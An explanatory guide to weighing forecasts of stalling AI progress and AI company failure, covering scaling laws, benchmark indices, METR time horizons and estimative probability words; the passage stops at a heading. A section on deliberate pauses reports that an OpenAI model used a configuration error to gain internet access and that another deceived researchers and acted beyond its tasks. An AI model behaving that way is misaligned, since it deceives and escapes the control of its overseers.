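# How to weigh forecasts that AI progress will stall or that an AI developer will fail

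## What a forecast of stalling AI progress is

A forecast of stalling AI progress is a prediction that AI systems will soon stop getting better, or nearly stop. Strictly, a stall, popularly called a "plateau" or "wall", means that improvement on a named measure falls close to zero for a stated period. A slowdown is milder, with improvement continuing at a clearly lower rate than before. Researchers, journalists and investors make such forecasts, often alongside a separate prediction that a company such as OpenAI will run out of money. The accuracy of these predictions matters to governments writing rules, firms buying computer chips and students choosing careers.

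*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in Nautilus on 10 March 2022, is a well-known forecast that AI progress will stall. It is about deep learning, the technique behind almost all current AI, which trains large networks of simple computing units on examples.

Marcus's case included measurements that anyone can look up and check. He cited work from DeepMind and elsewhere on language models larger than GPT-3, in which extra size began to help less with toxicity, untruthfulness, and poor reasoning and common sense. He cited a Google paper that found bigger models more fluent but no more trustworthy. He also cited a 2021 contest at the computer game NetHack, where a program that ran on explicit symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

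Marcus also gave reasons to expect a limit. He wrote that the formulas linking a model's performance to its size and data are observations, and that observed regularities can end, as when Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, arguably slowed after holding for decades. The formulas also describe skill at predicting words, which he considered different from comprehension. An argument of this sort gives a reason to expect a limit somewhere, but no date for it.

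Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and were "perhaps" near a point of diminishing returns. The handful of test results and the argument about word prediction are not enough to show that this was already happening, so the date was a guess based on his own judgement.

There is nothing wrong with guessing. People who have worked on a technology for decades notice things before anyone has measured them, and someone deciding this year whether to build a data centre cannot wait for the measurements. But a guess should come with a probability. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a stall within twelve months, the builder can weigh that against the cost of an empty data centre. And if the forecaster makes ten unrelated forecasts at 20%, about two should come true; if six do, something is wrong with the percentages. "Deep learning is hitting a wall"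 gives no probability, so readers can't use it or check it in these ways. It also sounds more certain than Marcus seems to have been, since he wrote "may" and "perhaps".

Optimists do the same thing. Marcus opened his essay with a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Hinton told a conference in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Six years later, Marcus replied that it had not replaced a single one. Marcus later improved his own forecasting practice. At the start of 2025, he sorted his predictions into high, medium and low confidence, and gave low confidence to the possibility that no model worthy of the name GPT-5 would appear all year. These labels help, although "low" could mean 10% or 40%.

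### How developers improve frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. GPT-3 was one in 2020 but would not be one today. Developers have three main ways to make the next frontier model better, and many disputes about stalls concern only one of them.

The work starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds a network an enormous amount of text, has it predict each next word, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the correct word becomes more likely. The network also learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of them help with prediction. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, and developers count it in FLOP, which are single operations such as an addition or a multiplication. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that prediction error falls in a regular way as compute, data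 and model size grow. Researchers call the fitted formulas scaling laws. Under these laws, each further improvement of the same proportion requires the developer to multiply the compute rather than add a fixed amount. Pre-training therefore quickly becomes expensive, and it also uses up text.

Developers then train the model further by trial and reward, which is called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, began a line of models trained this way to reason at length. Checkers are easy to build for mathematics and code, where an answer either works or fails. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that checkers are much harder to build for tasks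 where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

A developer can also use more computing for each answer without changing the model. The model then writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, or tries several approaches, before answering. Computing used this way is called inference-time compute.

The gains from these routes add up, and may multiply. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) treats a model's overall ability as the product of its base ability, which comes mostly from pre-training, and a factor for reasoning. If one factor flattens, the product keeps growing as long as the other still rises, so pre-training can yield less for years without AI progress stalling. Optimists tend to overlook that, on this account, progress also ends if new routes stop turning up.

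Developers now use their own models to speed up all of this work too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and its estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is also very uncertain. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. A forecast of runaway progress based on this number relies on METR's judgement, much as Marcus's readers relied on his.

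### Benchmarks, the ECI and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, for instance, tests whether models can fix real problems from open-source software. The top score on its "Verified" version rose from 4.4% to about 72% in roughly a year, according to *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, a journalist's essay from soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. By the spring of 2026 it was nearly 100%, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). A benchmark this close to its maximum is saturated. Its score can barely rise however much models improve, and a careless reader can mistake that for a stall. A single benchmark can also make progress look broader than it is. The same AI Index found that a top model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of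 the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round saturation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on one common scale, and assume that

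score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is S-shaped and turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. The slope α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α = 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. Equal steps in capability therefore add 23 points, then 15, then 7, so the benchmark's curve flattens even when capability keeps rising at the same rate.

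Ho and colleagues then fitted C, D and α to 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be placed on the same scale, provided that other models link their tests. GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch's public index rescales these numbers to larger ones. The units mean little by themselves, and a single number can't show what a model is especially good or bad at. For example, several Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

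A time horizon is easier to picture. METR assembled a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each takes a skilled person, in most cases by timing people at work on it. For each model it then fits a curve:

log-odds of success = a − b·log₂(t),

where t is the human time in minutes and b is positive, so that longer tasks are harder. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, which gives t = 2^(a/b). That t is the model's 50% time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use GPT-4 as their example. Its horizon is about four minutes, so it completes roughly half of the tasks that take a software engineer four minutes. How long GPT-4 itself takes does not enter into it.

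METR's January 2026 table lists time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. These estimates are uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

The ECI and the time horizon mostly agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale tracks the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). By their conversion, GPT-4's score of 1.60 corresponds to a horizon of just under four minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to about three hours. So a straight line on the ECI corresponds to a horizon that doubles at a steady rate, and a stall would appear as a flat line in both.

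METR's time horizon may not mean what people take it to mean. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI systems, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute the exponential growth itself. Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that on real research work inside OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. If he is right, progress could be fast on one measure and slow on another in the same months, so a forecast about "AI" progress is ambiguous unless it names the measure.

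### Stall forecasts and what followed

The forecasts below are prominent ones. Nobody drew them at random, so a success rate computed from them would mean little.

- **1969.** Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks were highly limited, and doubted that more complex ones would do much better. Enthusiasm for neural networks cooled for over a decade, and Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early one, lost some of his research funding.
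- **March 2022.** Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". OpenAI released GPT-4 a year and four days later, and METR's series, though thin for those years, shows no flattening.
- **November 2024.** Press reports cited industry insiders who saw weakening gains from pre-training. OpenAI announced o3 within weeks, and on the scale of Ho and colleagues scores went from 2.16 for o1-mini (September 2024) to 2.65 for GPT-5 (August 2025), close to the usual yearly gain.
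- **August 2025.** Many commentators found GPT-5 disappointing and took it as a sign that progress was flattening. Opus 4.5 passed it on METR's measure by November, and a year after that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about a working week, on a revised set of tasks, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.
- **February 2026.** Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found its turning point already past, while calling continued exponential growth plausible. The year is not yet up, but METR's November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, points the other way; Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.
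- **November 2026.** The panel behind AI100, Stanford's five-yearly study of AI, wrote that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which shifts the frontier toward reasoning, as Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports. It is too early to judge this one.

Frontier progress did not go flat in any of the recent cases where a full year has passed since the forecast. That counts against the forecasts as most readers understood them. One such reader, a journalist, predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, then withdrew the prediction after seeing the reasoning models (*Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*). It is weaker evidence against what the forecasters strictly claimed. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to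 artificial general intelligence, which could be true even if models improved steadily for decades. And the reports of November 2024 may have been right about pre-training. GPT-4.5, a very large model without the new reasoning training, came out in early 2025 and scored 2.09, slightly below the much smaller o1-mini.

Minsky and Papert's 1969 proof was sound, but their guess about bigger networks was, in Marcus's words, "unduly pessimistic". Progress stalled anyway, plausibly in part because people believed the guess and put their effort and money elsewhere. A forecaster can be wrong about the technology but still correctly predict that progress will stall for the next ten years.

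Experts have underestimated AI progress more recently too. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) describes a talk in which Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the AI100 panel, reviewed the previous panel's 2021 predictions and asked why insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. His own panel warned that the next five years should surprise people just as much if the pace holds. Readers would learn little of this from the headline of Constantin (2026), *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*.

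### Stalled progress and failed companies

Predictions that an AI company will collapse need separate treatment, because either event can happen without the other.

AI companies can fail while AI progress continues. Marcus counted at least three that larger firms had "quasi-acquired" by the end of 2024, with little profit for their investors, yet OpenAI announced o3 that December. Fast progress can even cause a company to fail, because a developer has trouble charging much for a lead that lasts only a few months. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of one another, which is less than five months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

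The reverse is possible as well. A developer whose models had stopped improving could go on selling the ones it had, and would no longer need to pay for ever larger training runs. The chip industry offers a rough parallel: Moore's law had arguably been slowing for years, yet Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the US stock market in 2025, by the AI100 panel's figures. (Rough, because Nvidia's chips kept getting faster by other means.)

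People often confuse forecasts that AI progress will stall with forecasts that an AI developer will fail, usually by treating poor profits as a sign of poor technology. The AI100 panel kept the two issues separate, calling the pace of the past five years unprecedented but also writing, as Constantin reports, that "AI is not yet paying its way". Marcus also separated them when he reviewed his own predictions. He judged his claims about technical and economic limits "largely on target", but conceded that his comparison of OpenAI to WeWork, the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed, had not come true and that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who had just valued OpenAI at more than $150 billion.

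Still, a stall in AI progress and the failure of a developer would each change the odds of the other. Training compute costs money, so a developer that cannot raise any will train smaller models, and if several developers were in that position at once, progress at the frontier would slow. A visible stall would also frighten investors who had paid for rapid improvement. The strength of these links depends on cash, contracts and rivals' budgets, which benchmarks don't measure.

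## Working out what is claimed and how confidently

Forecasts about AI are often less confident than their titles, as Marcus's was in 2022, and checking usually takes only a few minutes. The procedure is:

1. Find the original statement, whole and with its date. Headlines and social media posts leave things out, and a long interview can contain two remarks that point in different directions.
2. Mark the hedges ("may", "perhaps", "many would agree") and the conditions. If someone says that progress will stall unless researchers find a new method, and they do find one, the forecast hasn't failed, because nothing has tested it.
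3. Identify what the speaker expects to stall, and by when. It could be the gain from pre-training, the top score on a benchmark, the usefulness of products or the approach to human-level AI.
4. Write down the probability that the speaker seems to hold. A range will do. If the wording fits anything from 10% to 80%, write that.

The last step is the hardest, because people rarely give a number, and the words they use instead mean different things to different readers.

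### From "cannot be ruled out" to "will"

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote in a formal estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the other man because he and his staff had read the phrase as much lower odds. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then put the same question to his colleagues on the board that had reviewed the estimate. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

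Kent drew up a table to stop this happening again. "Almost certain" was to mean 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" 30%, give or take 10. He gave "possible" no number because he wanted to keep it for events whose odds nobody could estimate. He also wanted no adjective in front of it, which would rule out "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought the table gave language a false precision. He never got it adopted as an official glossary.

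At about the same time, Wark measured the problem in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. He asked people to put a number on each of 41 expressions, and 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers replied. He counted a word's meaning as agreed if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Likely" and "will" passed this test, but "could", "expect" and "serious possibility" did not. The policy officers also gave consistently lower numbers than the analysts, so decision-makers took a word to express less confidence than the analysts meant.

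The phrases below run roughly from weakest to strongest. Wark's list did not include "cannot be ruled out" or "plausible". "Cannot be ruled out" is true of anything with a probability above zero. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the figure for "plausible" as an example in an essay on Anthropic's forecasts. The other figures are from Wark's analysts.

| Wording | Usual reading | Analysts within ten points of the commonest answer |
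| --- | --- | --- |
| "cannot be ruled out" | anything above 0% | no survey figure |
| "unlikely" | 10–30% | 80% |
| "plausible" | perhaps 25% | no survey figure |
| "possibly" | 50%, but answers ran from 10% to 80% | 53% |
| "could" | 50% | 60% |
| "likely" | 60–80% | 83% |
| "expect" | 80% | 64% |
| "highly likely" | 75–95% | 80% |
| "will" | 90–100% | 91% |

People gave "likely" about the same typical probability in studies from 1967 and 2015. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects older results, including the 1967 study, in which "likely" averaged 72%. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reprints the 2015 survey, in which the median was 70%.

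Readers still disagree about what these words mean. In a 1982 study, also in the 2026 collection, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises reviews which found that people mostly read a word the same way each time but differ from one another, so "likely" may mean at least 50% to one reader and at least 75% to the next. Official glossaries differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives the range for "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO. Kent was right to worry about "possible" in particular. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that Mosteller and Youtz pooled 20 studies covering 52 expressions and found broad agreement on most of them, with "possible" the notable exception.

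Many forecasters who take a stall seriously still think it less likely than not, and words for low probabilities are especially unreliable. In the 2015 survey, "highly likely" had a median of 90% with a spread of about 8 points either way, while "highly unlikely" had a median of 5% with a spread of about 17. Nobody can answer below zero, so some respondents must have given numbers far above 5%. But *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research by Teigen and colleagues in which people most often matched "unlikely" with outcomes that never happen. A speaker who says "unlikely" and means one chance in five may therefore leave the audience thinking there is nothing to prepare for.

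Adding a number to a word such as "unlikely" helps, as long as the number comes first. The same guidance describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues in which "unlikely (20% chance)" still pushed people towards extreme readings, while "20% chance (unlikely)" did not. A separate table of definitions is less useful because people often ignore such guidelines (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*).

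"Will" expresses the most confidence of the common estimative words, and it is popular because it is the ordinary way to talk about the future. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted more than 700 uses in the key judgments of US intelligence estimates since the 1950s, more than for any other estimative word. Commentators on AI use it just as freely, and Marcus's predictions for 2026 are mostly flat statements of this kind. It is fair to treat someone who writes "will" as claiming a probability of at least 90%, unless the surrounding text is more tentative.

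### How confidence grows in retelling

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, told the Guardian that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", and that this could cause a financial crash. But he called stalling "a minority scenario, like it's an unlikely scenario" (Milmo, *'We could hit a wall'*, 17 January 2026).

Bengio was describing a difficulty that nobody foresees now and that researchers fail to solve quickly, so a setback that they fixed within months would not count. It is less clear what would stall. Bengio spoke only of "advances", while Milmo presents the remark as being about progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. "Clear possibility" is nearly useless as an indication of probability, and is the kind of phrase that Kent wanted to abolish. "Unlikely" is more informative, and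 suggests 10% to 30%. Twenty per cent is a reasonable guess at what Bengio had in mind.

He gave no date, though, and the date matters a lot. If 20% is the chance of a stall at some point in the next ten years, and the risk is the same every year, the chance in any single year is about 2%. If 20% is instead the chance in each year, the chance of a stall within the decade is 89%.

Landymore's Futurism article on the same interview ran under the headline "Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall", with the "clear possibility" quotation directly beneath it. Every quotation in the article is accurate, and the headline keeps a "could". But "sudden" is not Bengio's word, and "speeding toward" implies that AI is already heading for a wall, whereas he described an obstacle that might appear and said he expects progress to continue. His "minority scenario" remark comes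 only near the end. The plural "experts" also groups people who made different claims. Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, appears in the article because he thinks language models are the wrong design for advanced AI, and someone can believe that without expecting a stall in the next few years.

The date of a quotation matters too. By late November 2026 Bengio was in the news for a different worry, as the title of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* shows, so anyone who cites his January remark should give its date.

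Optimistic forecasts also get stronger as they are retold, in one case by the forecaster's own company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that what he calls powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but added that there were ways it could take much longer. By powerful AI he means systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House in a set of policy recommendations that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its blog post about those recommendations, Anthropic made the stronger claim that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to Amodei's essay, which contains no such sentence. Redwood Research compared the wordings.

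Wark's figures put "could" at 50% and "expect" at 80%, though his analysts agreed on neither word. In an essay, Redwood Research tried to work out how likely Anthropic really thought powerful AI was by early 2027. Anthropic had told the White House that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which suggests a probability of perhaps 80% by January 2029. That is consistent with a fairly high probability for early 2027, but also with something like 25%. The essay uses about 50% as a working assumption for Anthropic's view, while its author's own estimate is 6%.

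The assumption affects what anyone can conclude later. If powerful AI has not arrived by the middle of 2027, that will be an ordinary miss for a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance, but it will count heavily against one who gave it 95%. Anthropic could have removed the need to guess by stating a probability. Redwood Research still gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, which seems right.

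### Four meanings of "diminishing returns"

Even a forecast with a probability is of little use if nobody can tell what it predicts. In his review of 2025, Marcus wrote that "many would agree we have reached a point of diminishing returns for scaling". Scaling means improving models by using more compute and data. Marcus hedges by reporting what "many" would agree to, and he gives no date or measure. His claim could mean any of four things.

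"Diminishing returns" could mean that each extra unit of compute improves a model less than the last one did. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 5 points to some index. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes 9 more units, while going from 10 to 100 takes 90 more for the same 5 points, so the gain per unit falls to a tenth of what it was. Scaling laws already describe this pattern, so in this sense the claim is true but is not a forecast. A more interesting claim is that the next tenfold increase will add only 3 points instead of 5, because the fitted law has stopped holding.

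It could mean that models improve less each year. In the same example, a developer that multiplies its compute by ten every year gains 5 points every year, even though each added unit of compute contributes less. If it can afford only to triple its compute, it gains about 2.4 points a year. Progress roughly halves even though the scaling law still holds, because yearly progress depends on budgets as well as on the technology.

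It could mean that users no longer notice the improvement. Landymore recalls that many fans found GPT-5 worse to talk to than its predecessor, even though it scored higher. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes will not notice that it has improved at mathematics. Users may also notice things a capability score leaves out. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test called Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. A firm that pays for thousands of such tasks would probably care more about the lower cost than the higher score.

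Finally, it could mean that scaling will never lead to human-level AI. David Bader, a computer scientist whom Milmo also interviewed, compared the attempt to "trying to reach the moon by building taller ladders". The comparison shows that this claim has little to do with yearly progress, since someone could add ten metres to a ladder every year and never reach the moon. Human-level AI could also arrive despite steadily falling returns, if it turned out to be close or if a different method covered the remaining distance.

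If a speaker means the last claim but readers hear the second, they may decide he was wrong while he still believes he was right. Roughly this has happened with Marcus's 2022 essay. In the 2025 review, he remarks on diminishing returns and, in the same sentence, observes that faith in scaling as a route to AGI has faded, so readers could still take him to mean either claim.

### Turning the slogan into a question

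Restating the forecast as a question with resolution criteria removes the ambiguity. The criteria are fixed in advance: a measure, a threshold, a date and a judge. For most people deciding whether to build, buy or regulate something, yearly progress is what matters, and the ECI can measure it, though how far to trust the ECI is a separate question. Epoch AI puts the recent rise in the best score at about 14 points a year, so half that rate is a natural threshold. A first draft might be: "The best ECI score rises by less than 7 points in the twelve months from 1 January 2027."

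That is already much better than the slogan, but a determined arguer could still escape from it.

- Epoch AI estimates all its scores together, so adding a benchmark can shift the scores of old models. A score written down in January 2027 may no longer match the table a year later. Both scores should come from the same edition.
- Epoch AI might also rescale the index, and 7 points would then mean something else. Tying the threshold to the gap between two old models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, solves this.
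- A model released just before Christmas 2027 may have no score until February. The question should go by release date and allow two months for scoring.
- A developer may have a better model that it keeps to itself. Redwood Research points out that powerful AI could exist inside a company before the public sees it, and the same applies to any record score. The simplest rule is to count only models that outside customers can use.
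- Epoch AI might stop publishing the index.

With repairs, the question becomes:

> Scores come from the edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index that is public on 1 March 2028. A is the highest score of any model released to outside customers by 1 January 2027, and B is the same figure for 1 January 2028. The answer is yes if B − A is less than 7 points, and no otherwise. If Epoch AI has rescaled the index, the threshold changes in proportion to the gap between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the index no longer exists, the question is void.

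A remaining weakness is that a large release in the last week of December 2026 would raise A and make a yes more likely, even if the underlying pace had not changed. Asking the same question with a July start would show whether the answer depends on the start date.

A yes would show a slowdown but not necessarily a stall, because 6 points in a year is still progress. Someone who believes that AI progress has stalled should also be willing to forecast a rise of less than, say, 2 points. If they will bet on the first threshold but not the second, they expect a slowdown and should say so.

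A precisely worded forecast can still be about the wrong thing. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research thought this had not come true, though the situation was "somewhat complicated", and also objected to the measure. Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster when it was probably writing most of the code they committed. So AI could write 90% of code without changing productivity as much as people would expect from that number.

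Before settling on a question's wording, it helps to ask a believer and a doubter for their probabilities. If both say 15%, the question doesn't capture their disagreement. In one essay, Redwood Research looked for predictions for early 2026 that Anthropic expected to come true and the author did not. Finding none, the author wrote a month-by-month timeline on Anthropic's behalf. The author also took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, then generously extended it to the first half, so the forecast fails if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems clearly cannot do the work described.

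### Whether a deliberate pause counts

The question has no rule for a developer that slows down on purpose. Such a slowdown seemed unlikely until September 2026, when one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Later that month, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Astra had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks.

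Both interruptions were short. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). At 14 points a year, 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points on the ECI. The new Astra came at most 47 days after the planned release, which is about 1.8 points of progress. Both figures are upper limits, because rivals could keep improving during the delays. Interruptions of this size would matter only in a year already close to the threshold.

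But if every leading developer took a longer pause of six months and otherwise kept to the recent pace, the best score would rise by exactly 7 points, and the technology would have shown no sign of a limit. Such a pause is plausible, since Bloomberg notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have said it would make sense to pace development.

A pause that flattens the chosen measure for the stated period is a stall, since the definition doesn't depend on the cause. But it is no evidence for the claim that scaling has reached diminishing returns. The worked question started from that claim, so it needs one more clause:

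> The question is void if, during 2027, the developer of any of the three highest-scoring models at the start of the year says that it suspended training of its most capable models, or held back a finished model, on safety grounds for more than 60 days in total. A hold ends when the developer releases that model or a successor.

Sixty days account for at most about 2.3 ECI points. The 2026 interruptions total no more than 58 days, so they would have fallen just short of voiding the question. The clause must also apply regardless of the score. If a long pause voided the question only when the ECI rose by less than 7 points that year, anyone betting on continued progress could win in a year with a long pause but could not lose.

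The clause relies on developers' own accounts of their motives, so a company with a disappointing model could say that it was holding the model back for safety. The two reasons can be hard to separate. OpenAI said it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", which is a safety problem but also makes the model a worse product. The arrival of GPT-6.2 Astra within two months makes it less likely that OpenAI was hiding a stall, although the test results that InfoCity reports for the new model come from OpenAI.

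News of a pause also goes out of date quickly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. For three weeks, anyone relying on public statements would have thought that training was still paused. The two months that the question allows for scoring late models also leave time for such corrections.

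Someone deciding whether to build a data centre should drop the pause clause from the question, because the data centre will lose money if demand for training falls, whether engineers ran out of ideas or stopped on purpose.

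## Testing arguments that a technical limit is near

Once the wording of a forecast is clear, the next job is to test the reasons for it. People who expect a stall often argue that AI developers are about to run out of something, such as text, electricity, money or ideas. In the long run they must be right, because nothing can grow fivefold every year for ever. But a limit that arrives in 2045 is no reason to cancel a data centre now. A useful argument from a limit answers five questions:

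1. What will run out? It should be an input that someone can count, such as gigawatts, or a method that someone can name.
2. When will that happen?
3. What is the evidence for that date, beyond the evidence that a limit exists somewhere?
4. What ways round it do developers already know, and how much could each one yield?
5. If the limit held and every way round failed, how much progress would continue?

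Pessimists tend to name the limiting input without analyzing it further, while optimists tend to list ways around the limit without checking how much they would yield. Both usually forget to estimate what progress would continue if the limit held, although they could do so roughly with scaling laws and some arithmetic.

### What a scaling law does and doesn't imply

Suppose that a language model's prediction error follows

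error = k · C^(−0.05),

where C is training compute and k is a constant. The exponent is illustrative, though early work on scaling laws found values of about this size. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by 11% again, and so does every one after it. Halving the error takes about a million times the compute.

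Returns per unit of compute fall from the start, and they fell throughout the fast progress since 2020, so "diminishing returns" in that sense are no reason to expect a stall.

A developer that multiplies its compute by five every year cuts the error by about 7.7% a year, compared with 3.4% for one that doubles its compute. Either rate can continue as long as compute keeps growing at the same pace and the scaling law holds.

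The law might not hold, as Marcus pointed out in 2022. Language is also partly unpredictable, so no model's error can reach zero. Many later fits therefore include a fixed minimum error, and in those fits the 11% applies only to error above that minimum.

The scaling law also doesn't predict what a model will be able to do. If compute grows fivefold a year, the illustrative exponent gives a cut in prediction error of about 18% over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR's time horizon grew about sixtyfold over the same period, and reinforcement learning contributed substantially to that growth. A small fall in error can accompany a large gain in ability, and in principle the error could also keep falling without anyone finding the model more useful.

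### If training compute stopped growing

Developers also get more out of the same compute through better algorithms, cleaner data and better training recipes. Ho and colleagues estimated that if training compute stayed fixed, progress would continue at about 0.3 capability units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), down from the recent 0.55.

That leaves about 0.25 units a year for growth in compute. If this part follows the logarithm of compute, as a scaling law suggests, we can calculate the effect of slower compute growth. The last column of the table converts the result to ECI points, starting from the recent rate of 14 a year.

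| Yearly growth in training compute | Possible cause | Yearly cut in prediction error | Capability units a year | ECI points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5× | recent trend continues | 7.7% | 0.55 | 14 |
| 2.5× | training runs stop getting longer | 4.5% | 0.44 | 11 |
| 2× | chips or electricity run short | 3.4% | 0.41 | 10 |
| 1.5× | budgets stay flat | 2.0% | 0.36 | 9 |
| none | training compute freezes | 0% | 0.30 | 8 |

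Even with a complete freeze, the ECI would rise by about 7.6 points a year on the central estimate, just above the 7-point threshold in the previous section's worked question. But the range is wide, from about 2.5 points a year at 0.1 units, which is close to a stall, to nearly 13 at 0.5 units, which hardly anyone would notice as a slowdown.

The central estimate is probably too high for a freeze on all computing, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on the same kinds of chips that train the final model. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of it went on serving paid use, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The rest went on training, research and free users, among other things. The figure of 0.3 units a year comes from a period when budgets for experiments were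 growing quickly, and some improvements only help in very large training runs. If experiments had to stop growing as well, 0.2 units a year might be a more sensible guess.

Help from AI models could push the figure back up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so its experience is weak evidence about what would happen if compute were frozen.

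### Training text

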